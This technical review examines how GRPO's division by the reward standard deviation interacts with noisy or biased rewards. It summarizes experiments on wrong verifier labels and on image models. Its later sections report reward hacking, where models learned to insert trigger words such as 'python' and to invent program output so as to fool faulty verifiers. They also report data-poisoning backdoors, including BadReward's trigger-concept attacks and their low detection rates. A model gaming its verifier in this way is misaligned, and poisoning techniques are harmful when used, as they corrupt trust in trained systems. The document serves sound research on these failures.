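| Quality × unusual wording | 48.48 → 53.82 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.64 → 55.15 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

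The first two columns are win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4o, with AlpacaEval's adjusted for length. The untrained model scored 31.92 on AlpacaEval. Leaving out the division improved 14 of the 15 results in the full comparison, which includes two further measures. Darling beat standard GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, but plain GRPO without the division beat it by 3.8, so leaving out the division accounts for much of that gain.

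GPT-4o was not the reward model used in training, so the gains can't come simply from fitting Athene's preferences more closely. But the researchers trained only one model per method, and the five measures are not independent of each other. On Arena-Hard, the error ranges for the two quality-only models overlap slightly, even though they leave out variation between training runs.

Leaving out the division also multiplies the advantages by σ, which changes the size of the updates. The Adam optimizer mostly cancels a constant change in the scale of the whole gradient. But as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* points out, the balance between the reward and the KL penalty still changes, and Darling's training objective includes that penalty. Some of the improvement might therefore come from a better step size or a stronger pull toward the original model, rather than from giving noisy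 groups less weight. Multiplying the mean-only advantages by a constant to match the average size of the standard ones would have tested this.

On mathematics problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong, the researchers found that dividing by σ made little difference. They say this is because such rewards contain no noise. But in a group of eight, right-or-wrong scores can't produce a small nonzero σ, so the division changes little even if some of the marks are wrong. The contrast with mathematics therefore doesn't show whether the rewards' accuracy mattered or just the limited set of possible scores. Testing accurate fractional rewards, or right-or-wrong rewards with errors added, would separate the two explanations.

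### Scores from a rubric

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* includes a comparison that does keep the step size roughly constant. Its reward combines up to three scores between 0 and 1. A language model checks the response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, with full, half or no credit for each. It also rates the response as a whole, and a program checks explicit requirements such as a word limit. The researchers subtracted the group mean and multiplied the result by 6:

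$$A_i = 6\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This gives the same advantages as standard GRPO when σ is 1/6, larger ones when σ is higher, and smaller ones when it is lower. For example, the best response gets an advantage of 3.0 when the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, but only 0.3 when they are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Standard GRPO would give it 1.22 in both cases.

In the test, a 7-billion-parameter model at first learned at about the same rate under both rules. Later, the version without the division improved faster and peaked higher, both on the training reward and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The researchers call this a diagnostic experiment and show only smoothed curves, with no final scores or repeated runs. The experiment supports the Darling result but is weak evidence by itself.

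The same paper measures the random error in these scores. The researchers took 100 prompts with 16 responses each and scored the same responses ten times. Without the program's checks, a response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time, which means training would make the response more likely under one scoring and less likely under another. The checks reduced this to 11.8%.

Dividing by σ can't reverse a sign, but it determines how much a reversal matters. These prompts were also relatively easy to score consistently, because the researchers kept only groups whose responses differed in how many explicit requirements they met. Reversals are probably more common in groups of nearly equal responses, and the division would give those reversals full weight.

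### Which people happened to reply

Human opinions can also introduce random error. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* trains models to answer Reddit users who ask for recommendations, such as films similar to one they liked. On average, about five people replied to each request in the film data. Rank-GRPO, the earlier method that the paper improves on, picks one of these people per training example and rewards the model for naming titles that this person named. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages before reinforcement learning began.

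An obvious remedy is to reward each title by the share of people who named it. This share is only an estimate of how popular the title would be among everyone who might have replied. If the true share is $p$ and $n$ people replied, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The paper derives that when the differences within a group are no larger than this error, dividing by σ still gives advantages of ordinary size, but which responses get positive advantages depends on who happened to reply. Suppose 12% of potential responders would recommend film A and 10% film B, and five people reply. The standard error for each film is about 0.14, seven times the true difference. If people's choices of the two films are independent, film B gets the higher score in about 44% of the cases where the scores differ.

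The researchers also varied how many people's opinions went into the average, once dividing by the group's σ and once using a fixed scale for all groups. The table shows the 2-billion-parameter model's average validation recall, the percentage of people's recommended titles that appeared in its list of 20.

| People averaged per request | 1 | 2 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale (two runs each) | 23.52 | 24.00 | 24.67 | 24.86 |
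| Division by the group's σ (three runs each) | 24.00 | 24.26 | 24.65 | 23.68 |

Averaging more people's opinions kept helping with a fixed scale, but with the division it helped up to four people and then hurt. The researchers think this is probably because averaging over more people allows smaller steps between scores, which the division magnifies more. This is better evidence than the previous two comparisons because it uses several runs and varies the amount of noise in a controlled way.

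The table doesn't show that dividing by the group's σ always hurts with fractional scores, though. Its runs sampled requests in proportion to the number of replies, so they often used the requests where the magnification is greatest. When the researchers sampled every request equally often, the average of all opinions did better with division by σ (22.53% recall on the test set) than with batch-level scaling (21.95%).

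### Random error and consistent bias

Random error mostly cancels over a long training run, but a consistent bias adds up. The earlier example of a 0.01 bonus in a tied group shows how quickly the bias can dominate.

Suppose the bonus goes to formal responses, which make up half of each group of eight, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.05. After the division, the gap between formal and casual responses is still about 0.2 on average, but the noise changes it by about 0.7 in either direction, so the bias is hard to see in a single group. Over $N$ groups, the bias adds up to $0.2N$ and the noise only to about $0.7\sqrt{N}$. The two are equal after about 13 groups, and after 1,000 the bias totals 200 and the noise about 22.

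Leaving out the division would shrink both totals by the same factor, so the bias would exceed the noise just as soon. It would still help, because groups with real differences in quality would then outweigh these groups.

A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score each time, so its errors are not random in the same way as those of a judge whose ratings of a response vary. The model's errors average out only if they are unrelated to any feature that training can make more common. Scoring the same responses repeatedly, as in the rubric study, can't reveal a consistent bias, because a judge that always overrates formal language will do so all ten times. The Reddit data are an intermediate case. Chance determined who replied, but the replies are fixed, so a request produces the same error each time it comes up in training.

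A model can also exploit a consistent flaw when rewards aren't divided by σ. Darling tested the reward for unusual wording on mathematics problems, and the model often earned it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO with the correctness reward alone. Darling's standard objective doesn't divide by σ, so the division probably played no part in this.

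### Image models that drift toward dark or garish pictures

Wang and colleagues describe what looks like a consistent bias in image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with GRPO and several reward models. With UnifiedReward, scores rose while the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, scores also kept rising, but the pictures became badly oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160.

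The researchers attribute this to an "illusory advantage", their name for the magnification of tiny score differences between similar pictures. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups and it failed sooner, which fits this explanation. But the comparison covers only two reward models, which also differ in what they reward.

Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses a model that compares two pictures at a time. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of the other pictures in the group that it beats:

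$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}(\text{picture } i \text{ beats picture } j)$$

Comparing every pair in a group of eight pictures takes 28 comparisons, which raised scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. The table gives results on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts. The same researchers created one of these tests, UniGenBench, in which another AI model checks whether the picture meets each requirement in the prompt.

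| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Pref-GRPO beat the model trained on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, with the largest gains in rendering text and in prompts that require logical reasoning. The fourth row is a control that keeps the reward model the same and changes only the form of the reward. That change accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points, so most of the rest must come from using a different model as the judge. However, the researchers report that converting scores to win rates also greatly reduced the drift toward dark pictures, and they conclude that relative comparison is the main reason for the improved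 stability.

This control doesn't test the division by σ, because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. The researchers argue that win rates help by spreading the rewards more widely, but the division cancels any change in scale. In an example from *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 give the same advantages as scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, namely −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Converting either set to win rates gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same advantages again.

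Win rates change the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. If seven of eight pictures score almost the same and a dark one scores clearly higher, the dark one's advantage is close to 2.65 with ordinary scores. With win rates it is 1.53, as long as the comparisons put all eight pictures in a consistent order. Converting scores to win rates may therefore have slowed the drift by limiting the reward for standing out, but it magnified small differences among the other seven pictures even more than before. This doesn't settle whether ranking protects against a bias that decides the comparisons themselves.

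The alternative explanation is ordinary over-optimization. If a reward model scores dark pictures slightly too high, enough training will produce dark pictures with or without the division. Wang and colleagues come close to saying this when they argue that shrinking the advantages would only weaken the updates, without removing the pull toward unreliable scores.

Their measurements of picture quality don't settle the question either. PickScore, a quality measure not used in training, rose from 22.42 for the original model to 22.62 after training with HPSv2 and 22.88 with UnifiedReward. The evidence that pictures got worse therefore comes mostly from the sample pictures, along with HPSv2's lower scores on the prompt-matching tests. The researchers also reversed 10% of the pairwise judgments at random, and Pref-GRPO still scored 67.92 on UniGenBench. This shows robustness to random error, but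 it doesn't test the effect of a reward model that always prefers darker pictures, because random reversals on average pull every win rate toward one half without changing the order.

Sun and colleagues come closer to testing the division. They compared DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, with a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On FLUX.1-dev, the GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with DanceGRPO but rose to 0.67 with their method. DanceGRPO also gained less of the reward it was trained on, so the drop wasn't simply a result of optimizing that reward more successfully. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, both methods improved the score, from 0.42 to 0.51 with DanceGRPO and to 0.53 with theirs.

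But their method also raises each score's distance from the group mean to a power greater than 1, which makes small differences count for even less compared with large ones. The improvement could come from this exponent, from the new divisor, or from both. A more direct test would train the same image model on the same UnifiedReward scores with mean-only normalization, rescaled to keep the average update the same size. If the pictures darkened just as quickly, the reward model's bias would be enough to explain the drift.

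## What do wrong right-or-wrong labels do under group normalization?

A verifier that marks each answer 1 or 0 can't produce the tiny score gaps that cause trouble with reward models, but each of its mistakes moves a score by a full point. Within one update, the damage depends mainly on how many other answers in the group got the same mark, while over a training run it depends more on whether the model can learn to cause the mistakes.

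### One wrong mark in a group of eight

Suppose the verifier marks $k$ of the $G$ answers as right. The earlier formula for σ then becomes

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and the earlier advantage formulas, with $k/G$ in place of $q$, become

$$A_{+} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

A false positive (a wrong answer marked right) gets the same advantage as any truly right answer in its group. Here is what one false positive does in a group of eight:

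| Truly right / wrong | The false positive | Truly right answers | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 8 | 0 → 2.65 | none | 0 → −0.38 |
| 1 / 7 | −0.38 → 1.73 | 2.65 → 1.73 | −0.38 → −0.58 |
| 4 / 4 | −1.00 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.77 | −1.00 → −1.29 |
| 7 / 1 | −2.65 → 0 | 0.38 → 0 | none |

With accurate marks, the group in the top row would have left the model unchanged, so its whole update is an error. In the bottom row, the wrong mark makes all the rewards equal, which erases a useful update. False negatives (right answers marked wrong) cause the same errors in reverse. For example, if one answer in an all-right group is marked wrong, it gets a normalized reward of −2.65.

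*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds up the changes over all eight answers. Its formula gives a total of 5.29 when the false positive is the only positive mark and 3.55 when the group is evenly split, though the paper prints 3.32 for the even split.

Most of this imbalance comes from subtracting the mean. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the false positive would get an advantage of 0.875 in the top row and 0.375 in the 4/4 row, a ratio of 2.3. The division raises the ratio to 3.4.

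A large advantage for one answer also doesn't mean a large update for the group. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong marks, GRPO's update for a prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-})$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ and $\bar s_{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the answers marked right and wrong. Mean-only normalization replaces σ with σ². A group whose only positive mark is false therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under standard GRPO, and 44% under mean-only normalization. The division makes the false lesson count about one and a half times as much, far from the factor of 302 for a bonus of 0.01.

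### Random mistakes

Let $\rho^{+}$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^{-}$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If it makes these mistakes at random, the average mark for an answer with true mark $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\,c$$

The $\rho^{+}$ at the front is a shared offset, so subtracting the mean removes it. What remains is the true mark multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random flips shrink the average mean-only gradient by exactly this factor. Under standard GRPO, the factor becomes

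$$\alpha = (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is now the standard deviation of the true marks for the prompt and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the share of the clean gradient that survives is:

| Answers that are truly right | Mean-only | Standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
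| 95% | 0.70 | 0.36 |

When nearly all answers to a prompt deserve the same label, wrong labels cause much of the spread in rewards. This makes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by too large, which shrinks the useful signal a second time. Standard GRPO normally gives such prompts extra weight, and the noise removes part of it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports measured error rates. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ is about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J$ is about 0.50.

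Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that in large groups the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\tilde\sigma$, so training still favors right answers when $J$ is positive but favors wrong answers when it is negative. They tested this on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, standard GRPO, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results are averages of five runs, each with 1,410 updates.

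| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Rad and colleagues predict that noise with a positive $J$ slows training but doesn't change where it ends. The noisy runs hadn't caught up when they stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they eventually would. With a KL penalty the endpoint does change, because the penalty holds the policy closer to the reference model when the reward signal is weaker. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for standard GRPO.

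At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of this. For a model that solves 12.8% of problems, $J/\tilde\sigma$ is 1.56 when all the mistakes are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. With groups of only eight, the difference narrows to roughly 0.75 versus 0.60, because false negatives leave many groups with no positive mark. Subtracting only the mean would give both verifiers the same gap. Rad and colleagues instead cite their long-run convergence rates, but those favor a verifier without false negatives, which is the opposite of what they observed.

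False positives also lowered scores more than false negatives when the noise was milder. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean labels, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives, over three runs each.

### Mistakes that affect the whole group

The formulas assume that the verifier errs independently on each answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined this assumption in 24,998 real groups of eight. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between failures within a group, although some of that may only reflect shared difficulty. Some correlated mistakes don't push the update in a wrong direction. For example, if a checker can't parse the reference answer and rejects all eight responses, they tie, every advantage is zero, and the model learns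 nothing from that prompt.

In one study, inverting every mark in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping just 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because a tied group stays tied when all its marks flip, whereas individual flips can break the tie. With a 10% false positive rate, 57% of groups of eight wrong answers have at least one marked right.

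### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, there is an obvious repair:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^{+}}{1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}}$$

On average, $\hat r$ equals the true mark. But it is only a shift and a rescaling, so dividing by the group's own standard deviation cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues' main version therefore only subtracts the mean. Their other version divides by an estimate of what σ would have been without the mistakes, which they compute by subtracting the variance that the flips should have added.

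To measure the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions. Each reward model then judged the results, with its continuous scores converted to 0 or 1. They trained small models on GSM8K, with these accuracies:

| Trained model | Reward model | Rule | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | Mean-only | 52.52% | 59.21% |
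| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mean-only | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | Mean-only | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mean-only | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | Estimated clean σ | 72.37% | 75.18% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Estimated clean σ | 76.47% | 79.12% |

The largest gain is 6.7 points. On programming problems, the mean-only correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

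Much of the 6.7-point gain may not come from removing noise. The researchers used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the mean-only correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. For AceMath-7B, with 2.0% false positives and 39.2% false negatives, that number is 1.70. Multiplying the learning rate by 1.70 and dividing the KL coefficient by 1.70 would have the same effect, so an ordinary search over those two settings might have produced the same gain.

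One of their tests with artificial noise fits this explanation. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama reached 71.04% with the correction, compared with 65.69% when trained on error-free labels. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularization. A better balance between the reward and the KL penalty seems at least as likely an explanation. Repeating the error-free training with advantages multiplied by 1.43 would test this.

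The version with the estimated σ changes the relative weight of prompts, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But its results are noisy. The researchers also trained with the plain repair and the ordinary division, which by their own algebra is identical to no correction. With one reward model, accuracy was 72.82% with the plain repair and 76.47% with no correction. With the other, it was 73.13% and 72.37%. Since the two methods are identical, these differences can only come from chance or some unintended difference between the runs, though the researchers read the first result as proof that the plain repair does harm. If the 3.65-point difference was due to chance, it would be larger than either gain from the full method.

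The estimate can also fail in small groups. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a group of eight with one positive mark has an estimated clean variance of −0.087. The software replaces this with a small positive floor. If the floor is very low, the division greatly magnifies that one positive mark, which may well be a mistake.

### Giving lopsided groups less weight

Shen and colleagues take the opposite approach with S-GRPO, which shrinks the updates that are most likely to be wrong. For example, when 10% of labels are flipped at random, 68% of the positive labels are false on a problem the model solves 5% of the time, compared with 10% on a problem it solves half the time.

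Their method assumes that a mark is wrong with a fixed probability $p$. From the observed share of positive marks $\bar r$ it estimates the true share, $t = (\bar r - p)/(1 - 2p)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies all the group's advantages by

$$w = (1 - 2p)\,\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

This is the weight that minimizes the expected squared difference between the observed advantages and the true ones. When the error rates are equal, it is also El Mansouri and colleagues' shrinkage factor α. They divide by α to restore the average gradient to its clean size, while S-GRPO multiplies by it to limit the noise. For the problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the first method would roughly double the update and the second would halve it. Both are valid, because an estimate that is right on average can still be too noisy to be useful.

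The weights for a group of eight are:

| Positive marks | p = 0.10 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With an assumed $p$ of 0.10, a lone positive answer gets an advantage of 1.11 instead of 2.65. At 0.15, the method ignores the answer, which removes lone false positives but also discards the first real success on a hard problem.

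Shen and colleagues tested S-GRPO by randomly flipping labels. With 10% flipped, standard GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO, and with 20% it made no meaningful progress in 100 steps while S-GRPO kept improving. The test was short and didn't include mean-only normalization, which also gives lopsided groups less weight. Standard GRPO's failure is also surprising, because $J$ is 0.6 at 20% flips and Rad and colleagues' model still improved at 0.3, although they trained for 14 times as many steps.

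Without added flips, S-GRPO averaged 49.7% on four mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 47.3% for Dr. GRPO and 46.3% for GRPO. It led Dr. GRPO by similar margins on two larger models, but those Dr. GRPO scores came from earlier publications. For all their own scores, the researchers averaged the best three checkpoints of a run, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

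S-GRPO was motivated by right answers reached through faulty reasoning, which the verifier marks correctly by its own standard. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* describes a related problem with lucky guesses. Random guessing on a four-option question would get about four of sixteen attempts right, yet when only one of the sixteen is right, it gets the largest possible advantage even if it was a guess. Not dividing by the standard deviation doesn't seem to help much. In that study, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.23% with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and 34.24% with GRPO.

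### When the majority answer serves as the label

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model without an answer key, treating its most common answer to each question as correct. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a rare success, which is valuable when the answer key is reliable, is a warning sign in this setting. If few responses are marked correct, even the most common answer had little support, so the label is probably wrong.

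GRPO nevertheless gives these answers the largest advantages. Each agreeing answer gets an advantage of 0.58 if 48 of 64 answers agree, but 2.65 if only 8 do. When the researchers sorted answers by how often they occurred, the common ones were mostly right, the rare ones mostly wrong, and those in between unpredictable.

Most marks can be correct even when the rewarded answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the marks were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label. If 8 of 64 answers share a wrong result that becomes the label, and the other 56 are wrong in other ways, 87.5% of the marks are correct, but the only positive marks are the eight incorrect ones.

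Yu and colleagues tried removing the normalization on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gain is about one and a half problems. The comparison also changes more than the divisor. The method is listed in the table as GRPO without normalization, but the text describes fixed advantages of 1 for answers that match the label and −1 for the rest, which would also remove the subtraction of the group mean.

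The full method first selects a more balanced set of answers with less ambiguous labels. Adding fixed advantages to this selection step raised the average score across three benchmarks by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a final round of ordinary supervised training on majority answers added another 5.9 points, far more than the fixed advantages did.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to cause

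Randomly flipping labels often does surprisingly little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. That study used PPO, and a Llama model in it collapsed with 30% inverted, so tolerance varies a lot between models.

An exploitable false positive is different, because the model can produce whatever triggers it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds directly. They trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, with four answers per problem and several deliberately faulty verifiers. The models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the test problems before training. Afterward they solved:

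| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

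At first, a model that tries to solve the problem earns a point about one time in five, while one that writes the trigger word earns it every time. As the word spreads, every response earns the point in more and more groups. Equal rewards within a group give no training signal, so the model stops learning arithmetic. This explains the plateau with "Certainly", a word that fits easily at the start of a proper solution.

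"Python" did more damage because it led the models to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. They had stopped doing the calculation by the time all the answers received the same reward.

Egashira and colleagues averaged the accurate verifier's advantages over the answers that contain a phrase to predict which triggers do this. Accuracy plateaued at 68% when the trigger was "to the result", a common phrase with a positive average. It fell to 2% with "Reason step by", which was about as common but had a negative average, as the model repeated the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative average but was less than half as common, and training was nearly normal, reaching 89%. A low error rate before training therefore doesn't rule out serious harm if the trigger is something the model can easily learn to do more often.

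False negatives are less dangerous than false positives, since a model can only learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

The same plateaus and collapses appeared with Dr. GRPO, so leaving out the division by σ doesn't protect against a trigger. But the comparison is a weak test of magnification, because with four answers marked right or wrong, σ is either 0.43 or 0.5 unless all four get the same mark. The division can therefore change the relative weight of two groups by at most 15%.

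Real verifiers have such triggers too. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock openings. The model trained against it eventually produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested noise correction on an exploitable false positive. It would probably fail, because the false-positive rate rises toward 1 and $J$ falls toward zero as the trigger spreads, which soon makes a rate measured before training useless. S-GRPO has a different weakness, which is that it gives the most weight to groups whose marks split evenly, and an all-wrong group splits this way if half its answers contain the trigger.

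The synthesis also lists the effect of group size on correlated errors as unexplored. Of its 46 training studies, 44 used a Qwen model. To measure the effect of dividing by σ, researchers would have to train on the same exploitable verifier with and without the division, keep the average update the same size in both runs, and use groups large enough for σ to vary. With 64 answers per group instead of four, σ can range from 0.12 to 0.5.

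## What have deliberate poisoning experiments shown?

When researchers poisoned training on purpose, models trained with GRPO usually picked up the behavior the attacker wanted. But none of these experiments trained the same model on the same poisoned rewards with and without the division by σ, so they don't show how much normalization contributed.

### Is GRPO immune to poisoned preferences?

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attackers who tamper with several stages of a chat model's training. They left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They argue that GRPO scores responses with a rule instead of a model trained on human preferences, so poisoned preference data never enters the training. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*,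 make the same assumption when they write that attacks on the reward model don't apply to GRPO.

This is true when a rule-based verifier provides the scores, because false preference data can't change a program that compares a number with the known answer. The protection comes from the verifier; GRPO accepts scores from any source. GRPO also runs on learned reward models, as in *DeepSeekMath* and part of R1's training. Poisoned preferences can corrupt such a model, and GRPO then trains on its scores.

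A poisoned reward model may not change the behavior of the model trained with it. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with PPO on four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even when they poisoned 5% of the reward model's preference data, the attack almost never succeeded by itself. Poisoning only the earlier stage, in which the model learns from example answers, also failed, because clean PPO training afterward removed the bad behavior. When they poisoned both stages, the larger models complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, but the smallest model still resisted.

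The earlier stage probably taught the model to comply occasionally, which gave the poisoned reward model something to reinforce. PPO doesn't divide by a group's σ, so these results aren't evidence about normalization. But poisoning under GRPO also requires the model to produce the rewarded behavior sometimes, because a selective bonus has no effect in a group where no response earns it.

### A poisoned reward model for pictures

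The most direct evidence on GRPO comes from *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack called BadReward. The researchers chose six goals for the attack, each pairing a trigger in the prompt with a concept that the prompt doesn't ask for, such as blood in pictures of a traffic accident. They trained reward models on a public dataset of 44,900 human preferences between pictures, with poisoned pairs added at a rate of 2%.

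The poisoning greatly changed the reward models. One of them, built on the ImageReward design, scored the picture with blood higher in 7.8% of test pairs when trained on clean data and in 89.8% when trained on the poisoned data. For cats in anime style, the figure rose from 38.2% to 88.3%.

The researchers then trained two image models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. Each group contained four pictures. For comparison, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the image model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new samples. Three AI judges voted on whether each picture contained the target concept. The table gives the percentage that did.

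| Trigger and concept | SDXL: clean | DPO | GRPO | SD 3.5: clean | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | 3.13 | 51.56 | 60.94 | 4.69 | 40.63 | 92.58 |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 2.34 | 87.50 | 52.38 | 1.56 | 87.50 | 67.58 |
| CEO, bald | 4.76 | 53.91 | 62.50 | 9.38 | 92.19 | 64.84 |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9.38 | 78.91 | 85.94 | 6.25 | 96.88 | 89.84 |
| Cat, anime style | 3.91 | 82.81 | 53.13 | 0.00 | 15.62 | 1.95 |
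| Old, eyeglasses | 26.56 | 96.88 | 84.38 | 7.81 | 92.19 | 87.50 |

GRPO training made the target concept much more common in 11 of the 12 cases. Routine checks would probably have missed the attack. On prompts without a trigger, one score for picture quality and one for prompt match changed by at most 0.6%. Human reviewers flagged only 0.83% of the poisoned pictures as anomalous. The best of six statistical detectors caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that also flagged 5% of the clean ones.

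The exception is the anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose rate rose only from 0.00% to 1.95%. The reward model had learned the preference, but the image model almost never drew a two-dimensional cat. Duan and colleagues suggest it therefore produced too few examples to reinforce. The clean model drew none in 256 test pictures, so its true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. Even at 1.2%, fewer than 5% of groups of four would contain an anime cat.

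This explanation is plausible but incomplete. For the second goal in the table, the same model started at just 1.56%, so about 6% of groups would contain a carrier, yet GRPO raised the 1.56% to 67.58%. DPO doesn't need the model to produce the concept first, but it reached only 15.62% for the cats, its worst result. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model has a limited ability to draw in this style, which would hinder both methods.

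### What caused the amplification?

Duan and colleagues argue that the online training loop amplifies the corruption. The reward model stays fixed while the image model changes, so every round of sampling reinforces the same preference. As evidence, they show that the target concepts gradually became more common as the average reward rose.

The loop matters in that repeated updates add up, but any successful GRPO run shows a gradual rise, including one with accurate rewards. DPO has no such loop, and it still beat GRPO in 8 of the 12 comparisons, averaging 73% against 67%. However, the two methods use the poisoned pairs differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect. The researchers also kept the poisoning rate at 2% whenever they trained an image model, so they didn't test whether the loop turns a smaller bias into an equally large effect.

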